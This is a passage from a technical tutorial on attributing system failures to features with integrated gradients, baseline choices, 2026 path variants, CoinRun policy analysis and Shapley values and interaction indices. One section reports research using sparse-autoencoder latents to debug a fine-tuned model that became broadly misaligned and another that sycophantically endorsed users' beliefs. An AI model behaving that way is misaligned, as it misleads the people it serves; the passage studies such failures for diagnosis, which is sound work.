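| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

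With the baseline (0, 1, 0), the engineer is asking why the system failed in glare when it had worked with an equally blurred lens and no glare. Blur is the same in both cases, so its attribution is zero. The baseline (1, 0, 0) represents a clean lens in the same glare, so blur gets the whole 1.0. Both answers are correct, but they would lead the engineer to inspect different parts of the camera.

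Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. A score near zero is not enough. Tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could make its score for "elephant" exactly zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect those changes. With a *zero baseline*, as with gradient times input, a feature whose value is zero, such as a black pixel, gets no attribution.

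A *blurred baseline* avoids this for many dark objects, because blurring mixes in the brightness of their surroundings. Blurring preserves broad areas of colour and brightness, so the attributions mainly concern edges and detail. This baseline would help diagnose why a model misread a road sign, but not a failure caused by a camera overexposing the whole picture.

An *average baseline* compares the failure with typical conditions. A feature at its average value gets zero attribution, even if that value is harmful. The average of many photographs is also a blurred grey image, which the network has never received.

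For diagnosis, the most useful baseline is often a successful case similar to the failure, even if its score isn't near zero. Only the features that differ between the two cases then receive attributions. This works well for sensor readings, or when a simulator can render the same scene without a suspected cause such as glare. It works badly for two unrelated photographs, because the images on the path between them are unrealistic overlays of both.

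*Expected gradients* avoids relying on a single baseline. As Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, describe it, the method averages the attributions over baselines drawn from the training set:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; x′)], with x′ drawn at random

The attributions now add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines. If the first three baselines in the table are equally likely, glare gets (0.33 + 1.0 + 0) / 3 = 0.44, blur gets 0.56 and load gets 0.2. Glare's attribution ranges from 0 to 1.0 across these baselines, so it helps to look at the spread as well as the average. If the training set contains failures, the engineer should draw baselines only from the successes, since the aim is to explain the difference between failure and success.

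Kamalov and colleagues describe expected gradients as computationally demanding because it needs many forward and backward passes. Sampling 100 points along the line from each of 100 baselines takes 10,000 gradients. An engineer can reduce this number by drawing a new baseline and a single random α for every gradient. The average converges to the same answer but is noisy with few samples.

### Noise and unfamiliar inputs along the path

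In the braking system, the last fifth of the line lies above the cap and adds nothing to the attributions for glare or blur. In a real network, the output can also level off before the line ends, but the slopes for individual features often stay irregular there. Because the output hardly changes over that stretch, the features' contributions from it must nearly cancel. One pixel might gain 0.3 while another loses 0.3. Completeness still holds, so checking that the attributions sum to the change in output does not reveal the problem.

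Vivek Miglani and colleagues reported in 2020 that these saturated stretches contribute disproportionately to the attributions. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) traced the output along the line for 100 photographs. On average, the output was flat at first, changed rapidly and then levelled off, and the gradients were noisier where it was flat.

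The points on the line may also be unlike anything in the training data. A photograph at 20% brightness might resemble a night scene, and the network's response to it might have little to do with the failure in daylight. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrated this effect with a function of two features. They moved a small bump in the function's output around a circle while explaining the output at a fixed point some distance away. The attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point.

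### Path variants from 2026

Several variants try to reduce these problems. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the order in which parts of an image appear, while keeping the attributions complete. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between baseline and input into components ranked by size, and introduces the largest first, so broad shapes tend to appear before fine texture.

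Murphy and Shrestha replace each input on the path with a range of random inputs. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with images of pure noise, gradually concentrates them around the photograph, and tracks the network's average output along the way. The attributions add up to the change in this average, not to the change in the output for the photograph itself. In the test with the moving bump, the effect was weaker but did not disappear.

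Myana and colleagues keep the straight line but change how the output's movement at each step is shared among the features. The share of feature i is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the shares are spread. The shares add up to 1, so the method is complete. But no share is ever exactly zero. Suppose the score were just 0.2 times the load, so that glare and blur had no effect. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues found effective for several of their networks, the method would still assign about a third of the score to each of the three features. For diagnosis, this is a serious drawback.

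All three teams tested their own methods, mostly on image classifiers. Kim and colleagues added pixels in order of attribution, then removed them in the same order, and measured the effect on the network's confidence. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their spectral method had a combined score of 0.34 with one network, compared with 0.16 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.31 for a variant that gradually sharpens a blurred image. With the same network, the blur variant scored better on pictures of pets, at 0.55 against 0.52. The spectral method took about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. In a small test on text, it performed almost as well as ordinary integrated gradients only when its settings made the two methods' paths nearly the same.

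Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure that Murphy and Shrestha reported for two networks. Its largest gains were on tests that use the sign of an attribution, which an engineer needs to separate features that pushed towards the failure from those that pushed against it. It used 500 noisy images per explanation. Myana and colleagues report attributions about 47 times more stable under small changes to the input than those of the next-best method, but an average lead of only 0.44% on tests of whether the highest-ranked pixels affect the output. Stability alone is weak evidence that attributions are useful, because dividing the score equally among all features would also be perfectly stable.

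Kamalov and colleagues propose a variant with a similar problem. It averages over baselines along the line from the original baseline to the input, which gives more weight to gradients nearer the input. In their noise model, this reduces the variance of the attributions to a third, and so the standard deviation to 58%. But it also halves the attribution of any feature with a constant slope, such as load, so the noise becomes larger relative to the attribution. Their experiments used three simple functions with artificial noise.

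An engineer with a few sensor readings has little reason to start with any of these variants, because ordinary integrated gradients with two or three well-chosen baselines is easier to check.

### Diagnosing a policy that plays CoinRun

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms got identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not distinguish these atoms.

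In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a policy for CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates every level at random. The policy has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, with the player's current velocity shown as two grey squares in a corner. It outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value estimate. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the value is roughly the estimated probability of finishing the level.

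The researchers explained the value, not the action. They also attributed it to the activations of a layer inside the network instead of to pixels. If A(x) is the set of activations for image x and F is the rest of the network, the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The baseline is zero activation, and the attributions add up to the value for the image minus F(0). The researchers approximated the integral with ten points, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

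They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few directions, most of which responded to one kind of object. They labelled each direction by looking at the parts of game images that activated it most. The resulting display coloured coins, buzzsaws and enemies according to whether they raised or lowered the value.

The trained policy failed in fewer than 1% of levels. Hilton and colleagues stepped through a few of these failures and found three causes:

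- A moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The policy moved too far right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid.
- The policy pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box onto an enemy.
- The platform where the character was about to land moved below the visible area, and the policy stopped short of it.

The first and third failures point to the policy's lack of memory, which the researchers say was often the underlying problem. Unlucky random actions often contributed too. The researchers selected these examples by hand and did not report training a policy with memory to see whether such failures stopped.

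They also searched for moments when the outcome differed sharply from the value estimate. In one, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the policy's behaviour.

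To test their labels, the researchers edited the network so that it could no longer use a chosen direction v. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v. They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The last row of the table shows the unedited policy in a game with invisible buzzsaws.

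| Policy | Failed at buzzsaw | Failed at enemy moving left | Failed at enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failure rates almost unchanged. This result is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture, because the researchers predicted what would go wrong and then caused it. The second edit also increased failures at enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

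However, the edited policy still avoided buzzsaws far better than the original policy did when the buzzsaws were invisible. The network must have had other ways of detecting them that the display did not show. The edits also only made the policy worse, and Hilton and colleagues leave open whether editing can repair a policy.

The attributions were sometimes hard to interpret. In the image with the imaginary buzzsaw, most directions had large positive and negative attributions at once, so the method was least clear in a case that an engineer would especially want to understand. Attributions to some objects also had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suggest that this happens when objects tend to appear together. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level and together should raise the value by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the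 wall. For the same reason, a positive attribution to the coin doesn't show that the policy would pursue a coin placed elsewhere.

The approach also depended on training the policy on many different levels. Two researchers judged between 70% and 96% of the directions to be interpretable when the policy was trained on 100,000 levels, but only between 4% and 53% when it was trained on 100. The policy trained on 100 levels also finished fewer than two thirds of new levels. The interpretability judgements were subjective, but they suggest that a policy that fails because it memorised its training levels may be especially hard to diagnose with this approach.

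### Language models

For a language model, the engineer computes integrated gradients for every number in a token's embedding and adds them up to get the token's attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros as the baseline. No word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

They tested this on a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The phrase "how many" had a high attribution for numerical answers, as expected. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the name "charles" had a high attribution for yes/no answers. This exposed an accidental association, which an engineer could test by changing the name.

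Attribution to tokens shows which words in the prompt mattered, but not what the model did with them. To help with this, a second network called a *sparse autoencoder* breaks down the model's internal activations into *latents*, which according to OpenAI are directions that people can often interpret. Because the same latents occur in every prompt, an engineer can average their attributions over many failures, which is not possible with words that appear in only one prompt.

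Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used this approach at OpenAI. They wanted to know how much less likely a bad answer would become if a latent took its average value. Testing this directly takes a separate forward pass for each latent, and their autoencoders typically have about 2 million. They estimated the effect from one gradient instead:

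δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the direction of the latent, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the answer is likely. Suppose the slope of the loss along d is −0.5 and the activation along d is 3, compared with an average of 1. Then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so returning the latent to its average should raise the loss by about 1.0 and make the answer less likely.

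Multiplying the plain gradient by the distance from the baseline fails in saturated regions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as a possible refinement but do not use them.

They first studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other areas as well. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They subtracted the aligned answer's attributions from the misaligned answer's, which removes much of what the two have in common, and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences. The second case used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

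To check the results, they *steered* the models by strengthening or suppressing one latent at a time while the model wrote new answers, which GPT-5 graded. Many of the selected latents reduced the bad behaviour when suppressed, and produced it when strengthened in a separate, well-behaved model. Fewer latents had these effects in a comparison set of 100, chosen because their activations differed most between the two models.

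The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was associated with outrage and extreme language, and strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The latent can therefore produce both faults, which makes it a good place to start investigating, but these experiments do not show that it caused each of the recorded answers. To test that, an engineer would have to return the latent to its average in the original prompts and see whether the bad answers became less likely.

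## Shapley values for features that interact

Integrated gradients attributes twice as much of the braking failure to blur as to glare because of how the score rises between the baseline and the failing case. *Shapley values* use only cases in which each feature has either its baseline value or its failing value. They measure the effect of switching one feature from its baseline value to its failing value, averaged over the possible combinations of the other features.

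### Dividing a joint payoff

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley looked for a rule to divide what players earn together in games where they can form groups, called *coalitions*. A *value function* v gives the payoff v(S) that each coalition S can obtain. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the solution as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects.

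Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can. Each party has a Shapley value of ⅓ because C's 2 seats are as useful for reaching a majority as A's or B's 49.

In a diagnosis, the features are the players and the failure score is the payoff. A coalition is a set of features at their failing values while the rest stay at the baseline. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

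φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every coalition without i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to S, and the first is a weight.

The weight is easier to understand from an equivalent formula. Suppose the features switch on one after another in random order, and each gets credit for the change in score when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average credit over all d! orders:

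φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ_π [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here π is an order and Pᵢ is the set of features that arrive before i. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can arrive after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. Multiplying these counts and dividing by d! gives the weight.

### The braking system in six orders

With absent features set to 0, the braking system has eight coalition values:

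| Features at 1 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Glare | 0 |
| Blur | 0 |
| Load | 0.2 |
| Glare, blur | 1.0 |
| Glare, load | 0.2 |
| Blur, load | 0.2 |
| Glare, blur, load | 1.2 |

Three features can arrive in six orders, and the engineer can read each feature's credit from the values above.

| Order of arrival | Glare | Blur | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, blur, load | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Glare, load, blur | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
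| Blur, glare, load | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blur, load, glare | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Load, glare, blur | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Load, blur, glare | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Whichever of glare and blur is added second gets the whole 1.0, and each is added second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The weighted sum gives the same result. Glare adds 1.0 to each of the coalitions {blur} (weight 1/6) and {blur, load} (weight 1/3) and nothing to the other two, so its weighted sum is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

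### What the axioms require

Four axioms justify this way of dividing the score. One is completeness, which game theorists call *efficiency*. It requires the attributions here to add up to 1.2.

Shapley values satisfy *linearity*, as does integrated gradients. If an engineer scores a run as 0.8 times collision risk plus 0.2 times discomfort, they can compute attributions for the two parts separately and add them with the same weights. Similarly, if the score is an average over 20 noisy runs, averaging the 20 sets of attributions gives the attributions for the average score.

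*Symmetry* requires that two features get equal attributions if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. Glare and blur meet this condition even though the formula squares only blur, because squaring doesn't change 0 or 1. *Nullity* requires that a feature that never changes the score gets an attribution of zero. If the vehicle's paint colour were a fourth feature and had no effect in any coalition, its attribution would be zero.

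Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all these requirements. The proof splits the value function into main effects and interactions, as Borgonovo and colleagues do for one-at-a-time analysis. Features outside an interaction get none of it, by nullity, and the features inside share it equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity lets us add up these shares. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its main effect, plus half of each of its two-way interactions, a third of each of its three-way interactions, and so on. In the braking system, glare and blur each get half of their interaction of 1.0.

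Beechey and colleagues state that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but this depends on the definition of efficiency. The original axiom, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, is stronger than the one used here. It also requires that if a coalition determines the payoff regardless of who else joins, its members receive all of it. Under the simpler definition, dividing the 1.2 equally among all the features would satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry. If paint colour were a fourth feature, it would be blamed for 0.3 of the 1.2 despite having no effect, so nullity has to be a separate requirement.

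If no interaction involves more than two features, a feature's Shapley value is exactly halfway between its main effect and its total effect. Glare has a main effect of 0 and a total effect of 1.0, so its Shapley value is 0.5. An engineer who has already changed one feature at a time from both ends can estimate the Shapley values without further runs. If the estimates don't add up to the difference in score, some interaction must involve more than two features.

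### Five answers for the same failure

| Method | Glare | Blur | Load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time from the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One at a time from the failing case | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Gradient at the failing case | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

All five methods give the same result for load, which has a constant slope and no interactions. Only integrated gradients and Shapley values account for the full 1.2, but they differ in how they divide the part that comes from glare and blur.

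Integrated gradients follows a path on which glare and blur increase together, so it reflects the steeper slope for blur that comes from squaring it. If the formula raised blur to the fifth power instead, integrated gradients would give blur 5/6 and glare 1/6. The Shapley values would still be equal, because they use only the formula's outputs when each feature is 0 or 1.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes this difference geometrically. The baseline and the failing case are opposite corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between them, while Shapley values average over all the routes along the edges.

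The *Aumann–Shapley value* links them. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended Shapley's solution to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. We can approximate such a game by cutting each feature into small pieces that switch on separately. If we cut glare and blur into three equal pieces each, the Shapley values of the pieces add up to 0.38 for glare and 0.62 for blur. As the pieces get smaller, the routes stay closer to the diagonal and the totals approach ⅓ and ⅔, the result from integrated gradients.

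Neither division is always better. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1). Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to the second number, which is the one that limits the output. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither number raises the minimum on its own. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which do not follow from its definition.) If the function is instead the cube of the two numbers' sum, the output is 216. Integrated gradients then gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the numbers themselves, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

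When features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms alone don't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi add one set of axioms that singles out integrated gradients and another that singles out Shapley values. Each method's attributions stay the same whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients also gives attributions proportional to the features' values whenever the baseline is zero and the output depends only on their sum. Shapley values instead satisfy monotonicity, meaning that if raising a feature never lowers the output, a higher value of that feature never gets a lower attribution.

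When choosing between the two methods for diagnosis, the kind of feature is usually a better guide than these axioms. Integrated gradients can suit a feature like blur, whose effect at intermediate values may matter. Shapley values suit a feature that is either present or absent, such as an obstacle on a track. They also need no gradient, so they work with a yes/no failure score, for which integrated gradients gives every feature zero. With such a score, the braking system's Shapley values are 0.5 for glare, 0.5 for blur and 0 for load.

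### What a single number hides

A Shapley value of 0.5 doesn't show whether glare causes harm by itself or only together with blur. Two other systems have the same Shapley values as the braking system, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. In one, glare and blur each add 0.5 independently, so the score is 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.2·x₃. In the other, either one alone adds 1, and both together add no more, so the score is max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃. The three systems need different repairs.

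| System | Score after removing glare | Score after removing glare and blur | Interaction of glare and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (example B) | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Separate effects | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either enough | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The system fails above 0.5, so shading the camera is enough only in the first case. The engineer needs to know the interaction as well as the individual attributions.

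The *Shapley interaction index* measures it. For features i and j, let

δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is the interaction between i and j when the features in S are already present. The index is a weighted average over every coalition without i and j:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · δᵢⱼ(S)

For glare and blur, S is either empty or contains only load, and each case has a weight of ½:

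δ₁₂(∅) = 1.0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.0

δ₁₂({load}) = 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0

The index is therefore 1.0. For glare and load it is zero:

δ₁₃(∅) = 0.2 − 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0

δ₁₃({blur}) = 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0

However, an index of zero doesn't prove that two features act independently. In the parliament, A and B have an interaction of +1 when C is absent, because they need each other to pass a vote. When C is present, their interaction is −1, because either of them can pass a vote with C. These values cancel to give an index of zero, even though no party can pass a vote alone.

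### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

The Shapley values already add up to the whole 1.2, so adding the interaction index to them counts the interaction twice. To correct this, the engineer can subtract half of each pair's index from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair. For the braking system, this leaves 0 for glare, 0 for blur, 0.2 for load and 1.0 for glare and blur together, which matches the formula.

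This correction can mislead when more than two features interact. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses a model in which each of three features adds 1 and all three together add an extra amount c. If c = 12, each feature's Shapley value is 1 + 12/3 = 5 and each pair's index is 6. The correction then gives each feature an individual effect of 5 − 6 = −1, which suggests it is harmless without the others, although adding it alone to the baseline raises the score by 1.

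The *Shapley–Taylor index* gives each feature the effect it has when added alone to the baseline. If the explanation stops at pairs, the index divides each larger interaction equally among the pairs inside it. In this example, the three features get 1 each and the three pairs get 4 each, which add up to the full score of 15.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) introduced *Faith-Shap*, which chooses the numbers that best reproduce the scores of all the coalitions. A coalition's predicted score is the sum of the numbers for its features and pairs. The predictions must be exact at the baseline and in the failing case, and the method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors for the coalitions in between. In the example, Faith-Shap gives −1 to each feature and 6 to each pair.

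| Features present | Actual score | Shapley–Taylor prediction | Faith-Shap prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Three | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features but overestimates what remains after removing one of the three features. Faith-Shap has smaller errors overall, but its values for single features do not show what each one does alone. Neither predicts the repair well, because pairwise terms cannot fully describe a three-way interaction. In the braking system, which has no interactions among more than two features, both give 0, 0, 0.2 and 1.0.

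Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with the example of 11 people on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person zero, because nobody can do the task alone. It then must give each pair +0.1, which suggests that the pairs cooperate well.

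A model can also fail because it lacks an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed Shapley–Taylor indices for a network that judges whether a film review is positive. In a sentence with the phrase "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in score. They suggest that a network without any such interaction cannot be handling negation correctly, so it needs fixing.

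### From games to machine learning

Statisticians first used Shapley values to divide the goodness of fit of a linear regression among its predictors. In 2009 Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague applied them to individual predictions by retraining the model on every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later kept the model fixed. In 2016 Anupam Datta and colleagues replaced absent features with independently drawn values, which breaks the correlations between features. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought several methods together in 2017 under the name SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, credit SHAP with popularising Shapley values in machine learning.

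These methods use the same rule to divide the score but can give very different attributions because they model absent features differently. Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique answer only after someone has chosen the value function, so Sundararajan and Najmi object to using the theorem as evidence for any one of these methods. The braking example set absent features to a baseline. The next section compares that choice with others and explains how to estimate the values when there are too many coalitions to run.

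### Shapley effects

In 2014 Art Owen used a different value function to find out which features matter across many cases:

v(S) = V[E(Y | X_S)]

This is the variance in the output Y that knowing the features in S would explain. It is zero when S is empty and equals the full variance when S contains every feature. The resulting Shapley values, called *Shapley effects*, divide the variance among the features.

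When features vary independently, a feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices. The table gives all three as shares of the variance for the braking system, with each feature uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Feature | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Load | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

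The Shapley effects add up to 1 because glare and blur each get half of their interaction. Blur's Shapley effect is more than twice glare's, even though their Shapley values for the recorded failure are equal. This is because Shapley effects, like Sobol indices, cover the whole range of conditions.

The main advantage of Shapley effects is that they still add up when features are correlated, as glare and blur might be if drivers rarely clean their lenses in sunny weather. The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can get a share because it helps to predict another feature. A high Shapley effect therefore doesn't prove that the policy uses that feature.

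### Do the axioms make the numbers useful?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a division can satisfy all the axioms and still not be a useful explanation. They particularly criticize linearity's rule for adding two games, because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. Without that rule, many other methods of division would satisfy the remaining axioms.

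One example is a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, they all get the same Shapley value, whatever the features' values are. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But adding 1 to the first input raises the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. Equal shares make more sense for percentage changes, since increasing either input by 10% has the same effect. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives each feature 0.5, so it shares this limitation.

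Kumar and colleagues also show that a positive attribution doesn't indicate which way to change a feature. For the function 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2. But 2 is the function's maximum, so increasing x from there would lower the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the failing case on features nobody can change. If a delivery vehicle has to carry a full load, the engineer can use (0, 0, 1) as the baseline, so that only glare and blur receive attributions. This makes the result more relevant, but Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value still averages many changes and doesn't predict the effect of any one of them. In the braking system, blur has a Shapley value of 0.5, but cleaning the lens lowers the score by 1.0.

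Another objection is that people usually want to know which cause was necessary, and an average over all coalitions doesn't show this. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle whose wings grow longer only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If both mutations are present, the temperature is necessary but neither mutation is. The Shapley values would be ⅔ for temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. This ranking is sensible, but an engineer could not tell from the values that removing either mutation alone would change nothing.

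*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further than earlier criticism by proving that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones, even in functions whose inputs and outputs are only true or false. It calls a feature relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, in answer to the possible objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things.

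A simple version of the pendulum in example A shows how an important feature can have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the score is the size of the rod's tilt as a fraction of the limit, and the effects of two pushes simply add. One push tilts the rod 1.6 times the limit to the right and the other tilts it 0.4 times the limit to the left, so together they tilt it 1.2 times the limit to the right. Adding the left push to the baseline raises the score by 0.4, but adding it after the right push lowers the score by 0.4. The left push's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, even though the rod would have tilted further without it.

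*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such problems arise because Shapley values include coalitions that should not count in an explanation. Christopher Frye and colleagues had already proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives up symmetry. If the lens was always blurred before the glare appeared, glare would get the whole 1.0. The result then depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

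Sarpong and Commey accept that every attribution depends on such choices and ask researchers to report them. Reporting them makes results easier to compare and check, but it doesn't show an engineer what to repair. For a system with few features, the engineer can often learn that from the coalition values. The eight scores for the braking system show directly that removing either glare or blur lowers the score to 0.2, so an engineer who has run all eight cases should keep those scores alongside the three Shapley values.

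## Estimating Shapley values: absent features, sampling and cost

In the braking system, setting an absent feature to 0 was easy because 0 meant no glare, no blur or no load. A network that takes 40 sensor readings can't run on 25 of them, so for each coalition the engineer has to fill in values for the absent readings. The choice of values can change which features the failure is attributed to.

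### What the model receives when a feature is absent

Sundararajan and Najmi compare several options, of which three matter most here. In each, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present:

Fixed: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The *fixed* option gives each absent feature its baseline value. The *marginal* option draws the absent features from recorded data, regardless of the present features' values, and averages the output over many draws. The *conditional* option does the same but draws only from cases that match the present features. If lenses in the recorded data are usually dirty on sunny days, a conditional draw for blur will usually be high when the present features include high glare.

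*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that outputs x₁. A second feature, x₂, always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input is (1, 1).

| | Fixed at 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with x₁ present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with x₂ present | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
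| Score with both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional scores differ only because of the case where x₂ is the only feature present. A marginal draw then sets x₁ to 0 half of the time, so the average output is 0.5. A conditional draw must match x₂, so x₁ is always 1, and x₂ gets half of the credit in the conditional scores even though the model never uses it. The scores computed with fixed values add up to 1 because they explain the difference from the output at (0, 0), while the marginal and conditional scores explain the difference from the average output.

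### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their software used marginal averages as an easier approximation. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) tried to improve the approximation, because treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues argued instead that marginal averages were the right choice.

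The argument for marginal draws is based on cause and effect inside the program. The program's inputs cause its output, and setting one input by hand doesn't change the others. To measure the effect of one input, an engineer should therefore keep drawing the others from their usual distribution. The engineer doesn't need to know what causes what outside the program.

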